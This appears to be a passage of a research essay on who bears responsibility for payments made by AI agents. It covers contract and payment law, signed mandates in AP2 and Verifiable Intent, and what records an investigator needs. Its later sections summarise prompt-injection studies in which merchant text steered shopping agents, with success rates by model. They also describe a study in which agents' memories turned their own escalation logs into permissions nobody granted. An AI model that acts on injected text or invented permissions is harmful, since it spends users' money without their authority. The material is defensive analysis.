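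Quoine argued that the contracts failed for unilateral mistake. This defence requires that one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and that the other side knew of the mistake. A version in equity can apply if the other side ought to have known, but it also requires unconscionable conduct. No human on either side knew the trades were taking place, so Quoine asked the court to consider what the parties would have known if they had met on a trading floor. Four of the five judges rejected this as artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had reserved no right to review the results.

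The majority looked instead at the programmer. The trial judge had considered what Boonen knew when he wrote the relevant code. The majority extended the period up to the moment of contract, to cover someone who learns of a mistake later and lets the program keep running to exploit it. It asked whether Boonen had programmed the fallback price knowing, or having reason to know, that only a mistaken party would ever accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of that.

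The evidence suggested otherwise. Boonen had twice lowered the fallback price, from "a very high number" to 50 and then to 10, and had mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He didn't know about Quoine's failure until after the trades. The majority also thought the customers had been mistaken only about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the contract. Quoine therefore lost on breach of contract, though it won its appeal against a separate finding of breach of trust.

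Jonathan Mance dissented. He called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and thought a court should ask whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would at once have seen a fundamental error. Boonen had seen one, and at 6.15 the next morning he emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance would have let Quoine cancel the trades, since the parties could have reversed them and no one suggested that this would harm B2C2 or third parties.

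The majority's method depends on the software being deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input. A court can then trace an output back to a person who chose the rule behind it. Nobody at the payments firm wrote a rule that a scan plus an ambiguous message counts as delivery, and the company that trained the model had never heard of this seller. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

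Some of the reasoning still carries over. The $500,000 and 0.85 figures are fixed rules, and a court could ask what the operations staff knew when they entered them. It could also ask whether anyone later noticed the agent accepting weak evidence but left it running. Dated notes of the reasons for each change would be useful evidence, as would any complaints or alerts that followed. Boonen's reasons for lowering his price were evidence of this kind.

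Mance's test would be easier to apply to a system that interprets, because it doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the result. But it covers only glaring errors, such as a price 250 times the market rate, which any trader would see is wrong. A $250,000 release backed by a carrier's scan looks quite ordinary.

### Who bears an unauthorized payment?

Payment law often allocates losses between a customer and a bank without examining the customer's instructions to an agent. A June 2026 note from the law firm Goodwin, *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, describes this kind of dispute as largely settled in the United States. Under Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts, a transfer counts as authorized if the consumer gave the agent the credentials, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. Transfers by the agent stop counting as authorized once the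 consumer tells the bank that the permission has ended. The bank therefore needs evidence that the consumer handed over the credentials, and a consumer who revoked permission needs evidence of having told the bank.

Under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, the test is whether whoever initiated the payment had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks an agent that exceeds its actual authority arguably still meets this test. If so, the consumer loses the usual protection against unauthorized use, which typically caps the consumer's loss at $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A card customer can still dispute charges for goods that never arrived or did not match the agreement, and the merchant usually bears that loss. With so little case law on AI agents, "largely settled" may be a little optimistic.

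The $250,000 release is a commercial payment, so Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code would probably apply if the firm used a US bank transfer. A bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a check of the customer's key. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the payment order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it. The bank would have to produce the agreement and show that it followed the procedure at 14:23:07, but it would not have to explain the buyer's message or the 0.87.

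The $100,000 policy would matter to the bank only if the firm had told the bank about it. Article 4A also requires the bank to show that it complied with any written agreement or instruction from the customer restricting the orders it may accept. If the head of payments had sent the bank such an instruction, the missing human approval could have shifted the loss to the bank.

European law is more cautious about treating recorded use as proof of authorization. Under Article 72 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive, when a customer denies having authorized a payment, the provider must prove that it was authenticated, accurately recorded and unaffected by a technical fault. Even then, a record that someone used the payment instrument, such as a card or an agreed set of credentials, does not necessarily prove that the payer authorized the payment. An access log showing that the agent's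 key was used might therefore not be enough, although the bank would reply that the firm deliberately gave the agent that key. Business customers can agree with their bank that Article 72 does not apply.

A Payment Services Regulation is due to replace these rules. The Council of the EU and the European Parliament reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025. Its transition period runs beyond 2026, so Article 72, as national laws implement it, still governs payments. The European Commission's 2023 proposal for the regulation kept the rule on recorded use.

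Disputes between a user and the company that provides the agent are different because they are usually entirely about the scope of the user's permission. Goodwin finds that existing payment statutes don't resolve this question, so common-law principles apply, and the result depends on "what the user said, what the agent understood, and what records exist". Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within every limit the traveller set, but leaves only one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The traveller can argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition of the permission.

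The buyer's complaint against the payments firm resembles the traveller's. The bank may have been entitled to make the transfer, but the buyer will say that the firm had permission to release the money only on delivery. The outcome depends on the terms the buyer accepted, whether the goods arrived, and whether the message could reasonably pass for an acknowledgement of receipt. A signed permission would help prove the terms, but only if it covered the disputed point.

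### Could the firm simply pay?

Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even when the employers themselves did nothing wrong. A similar rule for AI agents would make whoever deploys one liable for the harm it causes. The buyer would have to prove only that the firm held the money and released it although the goods never arrived, so it may seem pointless to reconstruct what anyone intended.

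There are good reasons for this approach, since the buyer cannot see the firm's logs and did not choose its software, while the firm can test the agent, restrict it and insure against its errors. Requiring proof of intent would reward firms for keeping poor records, because injured parties could not prove intent without them. It would also draw courts into arguments about a model's reasoning that no expert can yet resolve. Ayres and Balkin's objective standards avoid that problem too, and Article 7 of the Model Law shows that attribution can work without a finding about state of mind.

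But even strict rules have limits that depend on what people said and knew. An employer is liable only for acts within the scope of employment, and a court must know what the employer conveyed to determine that scope. If the buyer had inspected the goods and meant "I see it has arrived" as an acceptance, the release was correct and there is no loss to allocate. And unless liability is completely strict, a court will ask whether the firm took reasonable care, so it again matters why its staff raised the limit.

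The firm will also want to recover what it pays. It may have a claim against the seller for money received without delivery, against the carrier for a false scan, or against a vendor if the agent's software was defective. UNCITRAL expressly leaves claims over defective software to other law. The vendor would presumably reply that the agent had followed the firm's setting. To answer that, the firm would have to prove what it had asked the vendor to build, who had set the limit at $500,000 and what information had reached the agent.

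## What does a signed permission prove?

Engineers are designing permissions that are sent with an agent's payment request, so that a bank or merchant can check them before money moves and produce them later if someone disputes the payment. These permissions range from the access tokens that websites already use to digitally signed mandates for single purchases. A digital signature is a value computed from a document with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the document since.

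### What an access token contains

OAuth is the usual standard for letting a program act on a user's account with another company. The user logs in at an authorization server and agrees to let the program do certain things. The server issues an access token, and the program presents it with each request. The token contains, or lets the service look up, its issuer, its expiry time and the scopes it covers, which are short labels such as "email.send".

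*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a label like this leaves out the task, the permitted recipients and the chain of delegation. A payments scope would show that the payment agent was allowed to release money, but not that anyone had agreed to send $250,000 to this seller on this evidence. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests makes the grant much narrower by replacing the label with structured details, such as an amount and a payee, but someone still has to turn the instruction into those details.

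Another extension, token exchange, addresses the shared-login problem. A program gives the authorization server the user's token, usually along with its own, and receives a new one. In the impersonation variant, the new token identifies only the user, so the service still cannot distinguish the program from the user. In the delegation variant, the token identifies the user as its subject and the program in a separate "actor" field, so the service can log both.

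If the program passes the work to another program, the next exchange can nest the earlier actor inside the new actor's entry. Under the standard, these earlier actors are information only, and the service decides based on the user and the current actor. A token can therefore list a whole chain of programs even if nobody checked that each one was allowed to pass the work on.

### Authority in a chain of agents

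Nian and colleagues describe a chain in which one agent gives a task to a second agent, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service. The log contains the second agent's call, but not the first agent's role or the fact that the software chose the add-on while running. In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Tallam (2026) asks whether the second agent in such a chain should have the first agent's authority, its own, or neither.

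The standard answer in security research is that authority should only ever narrow. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed architecture for enforcing rules while agents run, defines the authority at step k of a chain as the overlap of everyone's authority so far:

authority at step k = authority(p₀) ∩ authority(p₁) ∩ … ∩ authority(pₖ)

Here p₀ is the person or organisation that started the task, and the others are the agents that handled it in turn. Adding an agent can remove permissions from the overlap but never add any. If no permissions remain, the workflow stops. The rule is meant to prevent a common failure in which a tool checks only the credentials of the agent that calls it. Without the rule, an agent allowed only to read delivery data could get a payment released by asking an agent with broader permissions to do it.

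Some token designs build this narrowing in. In a Biscuit token, for example, each holder can add restrictions but cannot remove earlier ones. Tallam reviews a related design in which every agent extends a signed chain. The design's reference implementations rejected all 600 attempted attacks and took 0.049 milliseconds to verify a token, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

Taking authority back is harder. If a token stays valid for five minutes after the head of payments withdraws permission, a clerk might make one more payment, but an agent could make hundreds. Tallam cites a proof that limiting the number of operations caps the damage however fast the agent works, while under a time limit the damage grows with the agent's speed.

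Even if every agent in the chain stays within its authority, an investigator needs a record of the chain. Besanson would attach six items to each action:

- the call chain, from the originating principal through every agent
- the planner, meaning the agent that selected the action
- the executor, meaning the agent that issued the tool call
- the tool
- the effective authority, which is the overlap defined above
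- the constraints that the system evaluated, with their results

For the $250,000 release, the planner and executor would both be the payment agent, and the tool would be the payment service. The call chain is harder to fill in, because someone has to decide who comes first. If it starts with the head of payments, whose authority for unreviewed releases stops at $100,000, the overlap excludes this payment whatever operations staff entered later. If it starts with the operations staff, the limit could be $500,000. It is useful that the firm would have to commit to one of these in the record before the payment, but the record can't prove that the firm chose correctly.

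The buyer also complicates the chain, because the firm was holding the buyer's money. Besanson allows for several principals and requires the system's designer to declare whether an action needs authority from all of them, which is the default, or from just one. If the release needed the buyer's authority as well as the firm's, "I see it has arrived" would have to count as permission, not just as evidence of delivery.

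Besanson also wants the records of a workflow kept as a tree, with each agent's entries intact. A summary such as "the agent decided X" doesn't show whether someone delegated the decision or the agent made it by itself. In tests on a simulated procurement task, SARC let through no action that broke a hard rule, as long as the encoded rules were exact. Besanson presents these tests as a check on the mechanism under controlled conditions, so they don't show how well an investigator could work with records from a real company.

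Without such a record, a firm can have an attribution gap, meaning a valid call that nobody can connect to a task a human authorized. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes such a call as more dangerous than one with no credential, because it looks legitimate.

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes a method that assigns every action to the delegation under which it ran, whether or not the user wanted the action. If a malicious document tricks an agent into making a payment, the method still assigns the payment to the user's delegation. This is reasonable because the agent did use that authority, but the entry is not evidence of what the user intended.

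### Three accurate records of an unwanted shirt

Connecting a charge to the task a user gave an agent is harder when different companies hold the records. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway, and the user disputes the charge. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account, the agent provider's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's records show the charge. All three may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

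An access token could easily allow a purchase that the user told the agent not to make. The user may have connected the agent to the retailer weeks ago, and the token still permits purchases today. The retailer cannot see the instruction not to buy because it stays inside the provider's system.

Luitel proposes a signed rule for each task and a reference number that all the companies share. The provider keeps the user's original request and converts it into limits that other companies' software can check. For the shirt, the limits would be to search for 15 minutes, buy nothing and pass no purchasing power to another agent. After the user approves the limits, the provider signs a record that links them to the account, the agent and the task.

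The reference is a random number for this one job. Every request includes it, and each company stores it with its own records. Because the number gives no authority by itself, the signed record has to include it. At checkout, the retailer would look up the rule, see that it forbids buying and refuse the order.

With the rule, the retailer could block the purchase before the user is charged, while the reference would make it easier for an investigator to match the three companies' records afterwards. The proposal depends on every company taking part. If a retailer ignored the rule, the user would have roughly the same protection as before.

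### How AP2 works when the user is present

Google's AP2 already has some of these pieces. Version 0.2, released in April 2026 and specified in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how much the agent pays, to whom, and from which account or card, and goes to the companies that handle the money. Each mandate has a closed form for one final purchase and an open form that contains only limits.

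The user approves mandates on a "trusted surface", such as a screen in a wallet app. No language model may run this screen. The protocol's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop hidden instructions from steering an agent, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker.

AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out a purchase with the user present:

1. The agent puts together a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout containing the items and the price.
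2. The agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain the same hash of the signed checkout. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different one.
3. The trusted surface shows the user both drafts, verifies the user's identity, for instance by fingerprint, and signs the mandates if the user agrees.
4. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
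5. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the cart it signed. The merchant's payment processor checks that the payment mandate belongs to the same checkout.
6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

The shared hash prevents anyone from attaching the payment mandate to a different cart. It also partly serves the purpose of Luitel's reference number, because an investigator can use it to match the merchant's records with the wallet's. However, the specification does not define how long each company must keep its records or how anyone would retrieve them.

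A merchant that followed AP2 would have refused to sell the unwanted shirt. AP2 requires merchants to receive a checkout mandate before completing a sale, and a user who had said not to buy would presumably not have signed one.

### How AP2 works when the user is away

If the user wants the agent to buy something later, the user approves limits instead of a cart:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate, which contain the limits.
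2. The trusted surface shows them to the user and signs them. Each contains the agent's public key, so that no other program can use it. The payment mandate also contains a hash of the checkout mandate.
3. The user leaves. The agent later finds something to buy, and the merchant signs the checkout.
4. The agent drafts the two closed mandates and signs them with its own key. Each contains a hash of the open mandate behind it.
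5. The merchant and the credential provider receive the open and closed versions, check the signatures and test the purchase against every relevant limit.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a worked example of buying limited-edition gold sneakers. The open mandates allow one pair of one model from one merchant for up to $200, and they expire after an hour. The agent finds the shoes for $199. The merchant confirms that the mandates allow the product, and the credential provider confirms that $199 is within the limit, so neither has to trust the agent or guess what the user wanted.

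If a merchant cannot tell whether a cart meets a limit, it returns an error, and the user then approves the final cart directly.

### How version 0.2 replaced the earlier mandates

Much of what people have written about AP2 uses the names from version 0.1, which came out in 2025. They correspond roughly as follows:

| Version 0.1 | Closest equivalent in version 0.2 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
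| Intent mandate | Open checkout and open payment mandates | Limits for a purchase in the user's absence |
| Cart mandate | Closed checkout mandate | One final cart |
| Payment mandate | Closed payment mandate | One payment |

The payment mandate differs most between the two versions. In version 0.1 it mainly showed the card network and issuer that an agent had taken part and whether the user was present, while in version 0.2 it authorizes the payment itself.

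Before the change, the intent mandate had a "Prompt Playback" field containing the agent's understanding of the user's request in ordinary language, which the user signed and the merchant could read. The fields listed in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* include no equivalent. The standard limits for a checkout are a list of allowed merchants and a list of acceptable products, by identifier, with quantities. Software can check these lists reliably, but an investigator who has only the new mandates cannot see how the agent understood the request or what the user wrote.

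### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard developed a similar system, Verifiable Intent, with Google. In May 2026 the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, announced that it had received AP2 and Verifiable Intent as contributions. Here too, "intent" refers to signed data, which may not match what the user wanted.

The Verifiable Intent specification defines a layered credential. In the first layer, an institution such as the card issuer vouches for the user's key. In the second, the user signs either a final purchase or a set of limits. If the user signed limits, the agent adds a third layer recording the purchase it chose, with separate parts for the merchant and the payment network.

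Verifiable Intent's structure closely resembles AP2's open and closed mandates, and both systems let the user show each company only the parts it needs. The main difference is that Verifiable Intent specifies only the evidence, while AP2 also specifies who must check it and at what point in a purchase. Trust in a Verifiable Intent chain starts with an institution that has vouched for the user's key, whereas AP2 also accepts mandates signed by the agent's own provider.

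### What a verified chain establishes

A complete set of AP2 mandates and receipts, in which every signature and hash checks out, proves that particular keys signed the mandates, that nobody has altered the cart or the limits since, and that the payment belongs to that cart. If the user was absent, it also proves that the purchase fell within the encoded limits. The payments firm can prove far less from "agent released payment, delivery verified, confidence 0.87".

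What a signed mandate proves depends on whose key signed it. AP2 has two arrangements. In one, an outside institution such as a bank has issued the user a credential, and the user's approval produces a signature with the key tied to that credential. In the other, the company that provides the agent shows the user the mandate and signs it with the company's own key. If the user later denies having approved anything, the mandate in the second case proves only that the provider vouched for the approval. The provider may have told the truth, but it also has something to lose in the dispute.

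A valid chain for one purchase also doesn't rule out a second purchase under the same open mandate. AP2 forbids the agent to reuse an open mandate unless the user has explicitly authorized repeat purchases or the agent has received a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. The companies that check the mandates may reject duplicates, but the protocol's security guidance does not oblige them to. An investigator would therefore ask the wallet or the card network what else the agent had bought.

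The larger limitation is that a signature doesn't prove intent. AP2's documentation calls for "non-repudiable proof of intent from all parties", where "non-repudiable" means that a person cannot credibly deny having done something. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes two kinds of non-repudiation. Signatures can reliably show that the holder of a key signed a document, but not that a person understood and wanted the particular purchase that followed, because a model's probabilistic reasoning came between the request and the result. The paper concludes that more cryptography won't solve this, and suggests involving a human in important decisions or formally proving that an action falls within the original instruction.

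*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), an independent security analysis of version 0.2, makes the same distinction. It requires verifiers to enforce the encoded limits but does not assume that those limits match what the user wanted. The researchers also built attacks that manipulate the agent before anyone signs, producing valid signatures for a purchase the user never meant to make.

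An agent can also misread a request when no attacker is involved. The documentation for version 0.1 described two kinds of wrong purchase. In one, the user approves a cart containing blue shoes instead of red, and the signed cart shows that they did. In the other, the agent buys something outside the signed limits, and comparing the two documents shows this. Neither covers a purchase that fits the signed limits but not the user's wishes, like the nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend in Wagman's example. Comparing the documents would not reveal that mistake, because they would all agree.

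### Where interpretation enters

Such a purchase usually goes wrong when someone turns the user's words into limits. In one of AP2's examples, a user wants two concert tickets for no more than $1,000, as close to the main stage as possible. The budget easily becomes a maximum amount, but "as close as possible" has to become something that software can check, such as a list of ticket types. Whoever makes the list decides whether the side balcony counts as close, and whether a slightly better seat is worth another $300.

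In version 0.1, the merchant could read the request in ordinary language and might either ask the user to choose among three seating options or pick the cheapest one that qualified. With the standard limits of version 0.2, the agent does most of this interpretation before the user signs. How an agent works out the user's task is outside the specification's scope, yet the specification describes the limits as a way to verify that a purchase matches the user's intent. The limits can do this only if the agent translated the request correctly.

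It helps that the user saw and approved the limits, especially when the limits are short and clear. A user will probably notice a mistake in "1 pair, $200 maximum" but probably not in a list of forty ticket codes, so how much weight an approval deserves depends a good deal on what the screen showed.

Some researchers want to automate the translation. Tallam describes PAuth, a system that derives the expected tool calls from a task description and warns about calls that don't fit. It completed all the harmless tasks in its tests and raised a warning in every case where attackers had injected instructions. This is a good result for catching calls unrelated to the task, but we can't tell from it how PAuth would handle an instruction that sensible people would read differently.

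Luitel's proposal to keep the original request beside the approved limits is simpler, and probably more useful in a dispute. When the limits allowed a purchase but the user wrote "do not buy it", the agent or its provider made the mistake, whereas if the user wrote "get me a shirt", the agent's reading was at least defensible. A log with only the limits would look the same in both cases. A court applying the ordinary test for an agent's authority would also start from the principal's words, and the limits are already somebody's interpretation of them.

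Sending those words to every merchant could expose private details, since a request may mention an illness or a birthday surprise. AP2 lists the content of users' prompts among the information to be protected. The provider could instead store the request and put a hash of it, with random data added to prevent guessing, in the mandate that the user signs. Merchants would see only the hash. In a dispute, the user or the provider could produce the text, and anyone could check that it matched the hash the user signed along with the limits.

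The payments firm would have faced the translation problem as soon as it drafted a mandate for the buyer to sign. Although AP2 is designed for purchases, the firm could borrow its structure for money it holds. Naming the seller and capping the amount at $250,000 would be easy. AP2's standard payment limits cover matters such as the payee, amount, payment method and date, but none covers delivery. Developers can define new limits, but each needs an exact procedure for deciding whether a transaction meets it.

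Someone would have to write that procedure for "verified delivery". It might require a carrier's scan and a click on a button marked "I have received the goods". The buyer's chat message would then not have been enough. Or it might accept any confidence score above 0.85. In that case, the signed chain would verify for this payment, but the buyer would have agreed in advance to rely on the agent's judgment, possibly without realizing it.

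## What must be kept of the signals the agent received?

The payment agent based its decision on a carrier's scan and a chat message, neither of which would be part of a signed mandate. To judge the decision, an investigator needs the information the agent had at 14:23:07. The firm must have saved it at the time, because people edit messages, carriers correct scans, and harnesses shorten long conversations.

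### Why the request and the payment are not enough

A language model's output depends on everything in its context window. For the payment agent, this would include the standing instruction, the carrier's response, the chat with the buyer, anything retrieved from memory, and perhaps the $100,000 rule. A log of only the instruction and the $250,000 release would omit nearly everything else that could have led the agent to release the money.

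Even a small part of the material an agent receives can change the outcome. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested shopping agents that read merchants' product descriptions. In one system, one added sentence switched the agent from the cheaper product to the more expensive one in all 30 trials, compared with none of the 30 trials without it. A log of only the user's request and the final purchase would show that the agent bought the more expensive product, but not why.

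### What to record about each signal

A signal is any input the agent used as evidence, such as a message, a scan or a stored memory. For the two signals in the payments case, the firm would need to keep the following:

| What to keep | Carrier's scan | Buyer's message |
|---|---|---|
| Exact content, or a hash of it with the text stored elsewhere | The carrier's full response | "I see it has arrived", with the messages around it |
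| Source | The carrier's tracking service, and the lookup that fetched the response | The buyer's account in the firm's chat |
| Who could have written it | A driver or depot worker for the status; possibly the seller for the description of the goods | Anyone logged in to that account |
| Time received | When the response reached the agent, as well as the time of the scan | When the message arrived, and when it entered the context window |
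| Version | Which status update it was, and whether a correction followed | The original or an edited message |
| Summarised or cut? | Whether the model received the full response or only the word "delivered" | Whether the model received the buyer's words or a summary of them |
| Authority | To inform only | To inform; whether it could also approve the release depends on the terms the buyer accepted |

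The source and the author need separate entries because one response can contain text from several people. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a system that assigns trust separately to each field of a tool's result. The firm could then rely on the carrier's status field and still treat the seller's description with caution.

Two signals may also come from the same source. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) presents a method for tracing an agent's action to its source that does not count a message as the origin if it merely repeats something. If the buyer wrote "I see it has arrived" after only reading the carrier's notice, the message would add no evidence beyond the carrier's scan. To check this, an investigator would need to know what notice the carrier sent the buyer and when, and the agent may never have received that information.

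When the harness summarizes a message for the model, the firm has to keep both the original and the summary to detect mistakes introduced by summarizing. Suppose the harness had shortened the chat to "buyer confirmed delivery". The model could not have noticed the ambiguity, and the mistake would have occurred in the summary, before the decision to pay.

The authority entry matters because, according to *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), an agent cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from malicious instructions inside the data it reads. The entry lets an investigator see that the agent treated information as an order, though it won't prevent the agent from doing so.

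### How merchants' text changed purchases

Several groups of researchers have studied this problem in AP2, Google's payment protocol, whose signed mandates protect a purchase only from the moment of signing. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) published the first of these studies, *Whispers of Wealth*, in January 2026. They built a shopping agent on Gemini-2.5-Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. The agent ranked one product first in all 10 trials when the product's description contained a hidden instruction, and in none of the 10 trials without the instruction. In another test, prompts from a malicious user exposed a different customer's data in 2 of 10 trials. The mandates remained valid. These results show that such attacks can work, but with one task and 10 trials per condition, they are weak evidence of how often the attacks would succeed elsewhere.

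In September 2026, Louck and colleagues tested three families of "Whisper" attacks on Google's unmodified sample software for AP2 version 0.2. In all three, the manipulation came from text controlled by a merchant. They also built a defence, A-VIP.

| What the merchant's text did | Model | Success without the defence | Result with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to look up another customer's payment methods | gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 90% of 50 trials | Lookup no longer possible |
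| Told the agent to alter the cart | gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 56% of 50 trials | All seven kinds of altered cart rejected |
| Made a factual claim about stock or about one product replacing another | gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 73.3% of 90 trials | None of 68 carts rejected, all 68 flagged for the user to confirm |

The first two rates apply to a persistent attacker. The researchers reworded their attacks over three rounds, and success rose from 32% to 90% in the first family and from 14% to 56% in the second. The third rate depends heavily on the model, since the same factual claims worked in only 23.3% of trials on gemini-2.5-flash-lite.

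Across 17 Google models, the factual claims succeeded between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time. The rate was 41.1% for OpenAI's gpt-5.5 and 1.2% for Anthropic's claude-opus-5, which sometimes checked with the merchant whether the cheaper product was available. The firm should therefore also record the exact model version, because a sentence that has no effect on one model may determine another's decision.

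How a text reached the agent can matter as much. When the researchers pasted a misleading claim into a chat with Google's consumer assistant, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant fetched the same claim from a web page, it followed the claim in all 12 trials. When the page did not contain the claim, it recommended the cheaper product every time. A record of the text alone, without how it arrived, could not distinguish the pasted claim from the fetched one.

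### A false claim and a valid cart

A-VIP stops the first attack by having the wallet identify the customer from the login session, not from an identifier the agent supplies, so the agent cannot ask about anyone else. Against the second attack, A-VIP saves a snapshot of the products, prices and currencies on display and compares the signed cart with it. An extra item, a changed price or a different payee shows up as a mismatch.

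The third attack produces no mismatch. The cart contains a real product at the displayed price, from the merchant who offered it, and the total is correct. The merchant's text falsely described the alternative, for example as no longer available, and the agent drew a sensible conclusion from it. No mandate has a field for that claim. Filters for smuggled instructions would not catch it either, because the text contains no instructions. If the claim had been true, the user might have wanted exactly the same cart.

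A-VIP therefore asks the user to confirm when the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest match and the user has set no budget. This rule flagged all 68 carts that the attack had changed. In a test of 24 honest requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice, the system asked for confirmation in all 16 without a budget and in none of the 8 with one. A manipulated purchase within a stated budget would presumably also go through without confirmation. The rule also misses a merchant who promotes the cheapest product.

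The snapshot contains product identifiers, prices and currencies, which are enough to detect an altered cart, but it omits the sentence in the product description that changed the agent's choice. To investigate that choice, someone would have to save the description as the agent read it and then check whether the cheaper product had really been unavailable.

The payment agent could be misled in the same way. Suppose the seller had attached a note to the order saying that this carrier scans parcels only at the customer's door. Even if the note was false, the firm's settings would allow the release, because it would be under $500,000 with a confidence above 0.85. To discover the problem, the firm would need the note and a record that the seller, who stood to gain, had written it.

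### When information turns into permission

In August 2026 Aviv and colleagues published a list of 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rated eight of them high in at least one type of deployment. Many of the threats begin with catalogue entries, tool results or messages between agents, which shape a mandate before anyone signs it.

In one demonstration, a user wants a camera for no more than $50. The merchant's terms and price quote suggest that the final price could be higher, so the agent writes a mandate with a limit of $80 and no restriction on who receives the money. The agent's consent check should have flagged this, but an earlier change to its instructions had weakened it. The user approves the mandate, and the merchant charges $80.

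Aviv and colleagues recommend that merchants' terms and tool results keep a label showing their origin and be treated only as data about the transaction. A merchant could then report a price but could not raise the user's limit. The authority entry in the payment firm's record would serve the same purpose for the carrier and the seller.

The severity ratings depend partly on judgment. Eight independent raters scored a sample of 25 threats and agreed with the original severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. The researchers ran the demonstrations on a system they built themselves, because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed. The catalogue lists missing audit trails as a threat, because without an audit trail, someone settling a dispute cannot tell who saw, approved or changed what.

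### An agent that reads its own log

Some signals come from the agent itself. Many agents keep a memory between tasks and update it from a history that can include their own logs. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, tested whether this can create permissions nobody gave.

The study used invented company histories from procurement, cybersecurity and finance. One model, the writer, read messages that granted, changed and withdrew permissions, and kept a structured memory of the permissions in force. A second model, the executor, received a request and this memory but not the original messages. A hidden ledger determined which requests were authorized.

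For the log experiment, the researchers made two copies of each saved memory. After every request, they added a line to the history and had the writer update the memory. For one copy, the line reported what the executor had just decided, and for the other, it was an irrelevant notice. They went through the requests three times, with seven writers and two executors.

The writers created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own log lines, compared with 4 in the control. In one case, the executor had correctly escalated an unauthorized $5,700 order for coffee service instead of placing it. The writer turned the log line recording that escalation into an active permission for the same buyer, supplier and amount.

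These false permissions affected legitimate requests more than unauthorized ones. After three rounds, executors carried out 2.7 percentage points more of the unauthorized requests than in the control, and 14.3 points fewer of the legitimate ones. In cybersecurity, the memories had also lost some genuine permissions, though the researchers could not trace which log lines were responsible.

In finance, the agent's log made almost no difference. Executors carried out 42.9% of unauthorized requests with the log lines and 42.6% without them, and about 97% of legitimate requests in both cases. The study does not explain why. The executors may have escalated or declined less often in finance, which left fewer refusals for the writer to misread.

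The finance result isn't reassuring, however, because the error rate was already high before the log was added. In the main experiment, executors carried out 45.9% of unauthorized finance requests when the writer updated its memory from new messages alone. Usually, someone without authority had repeated an old or incorrect permission in a message, and the writer recorded it as current. In the payments firm, the $500,000 mentioned in a status message could similarly replace the head of payments' $100,000 in the agent's memory.

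Cerruti and colleagues tried deleting every permission record that cited anyone not entitled to grant permissions. In finance, this reduced unauthorized actions from 45.8% to 1.2%, but legitimate actions also fell from 98.8% to 28.0% because the filter deleted genuine permissions that also cited a colleague. The filter made no difference in cybersecurity, where the records cited the right person but were often out of date. A log therefore can't rely on the source of a permission alone to show whether the agent received the current version.

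Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three blocks of messages worked better. Unauthorized finance actions fell to 0.7%, with no loss of legitimate ones. But later updates could bring errors back, and rebuilding is possible only if someone has kept the original messages.

### Tracking where data came from

Provenance is the recorded origin and handling of a piece of data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests describing an agent's work in the vocabulary of W3C PROV, a web standard for provenance. A PROV record for the payments case would show that a tracking lookup generated the scan, that the agent made the lookup, and that the agent acted on behalf of the firm. The records form a graph that an investigator can follow back from the payment.

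Some systems use provenance while the agent is running to keep untrusted data from being treated as instructions. CaMeL, for example, divides the work between a privileged part, which plans from the user's request, and a quarantined part, which reads untrusted material. FIDES attaches labels to data and checks them before a sensitive tool call. With such a design, the firm could prevent a chat message from changing the payee or the standing instruction.

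The agent has to use outside data to decide whether the goods arrived, so a rule that no untrusted text may affect a release would block every release. The buyer's message has to count as evidence, and labeling it untrusted does not show whether the agent gave it too much weight.

Provenance also usually shows only that a signal was available to the agent. *TRACER* (2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a text-recognition tool and never uses the result, or that cites one source while relying on another. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) notes of its own graphs that "observable binding is not causal dependency", meaning that a recorded link between two steps does not prove that the first caused the second.

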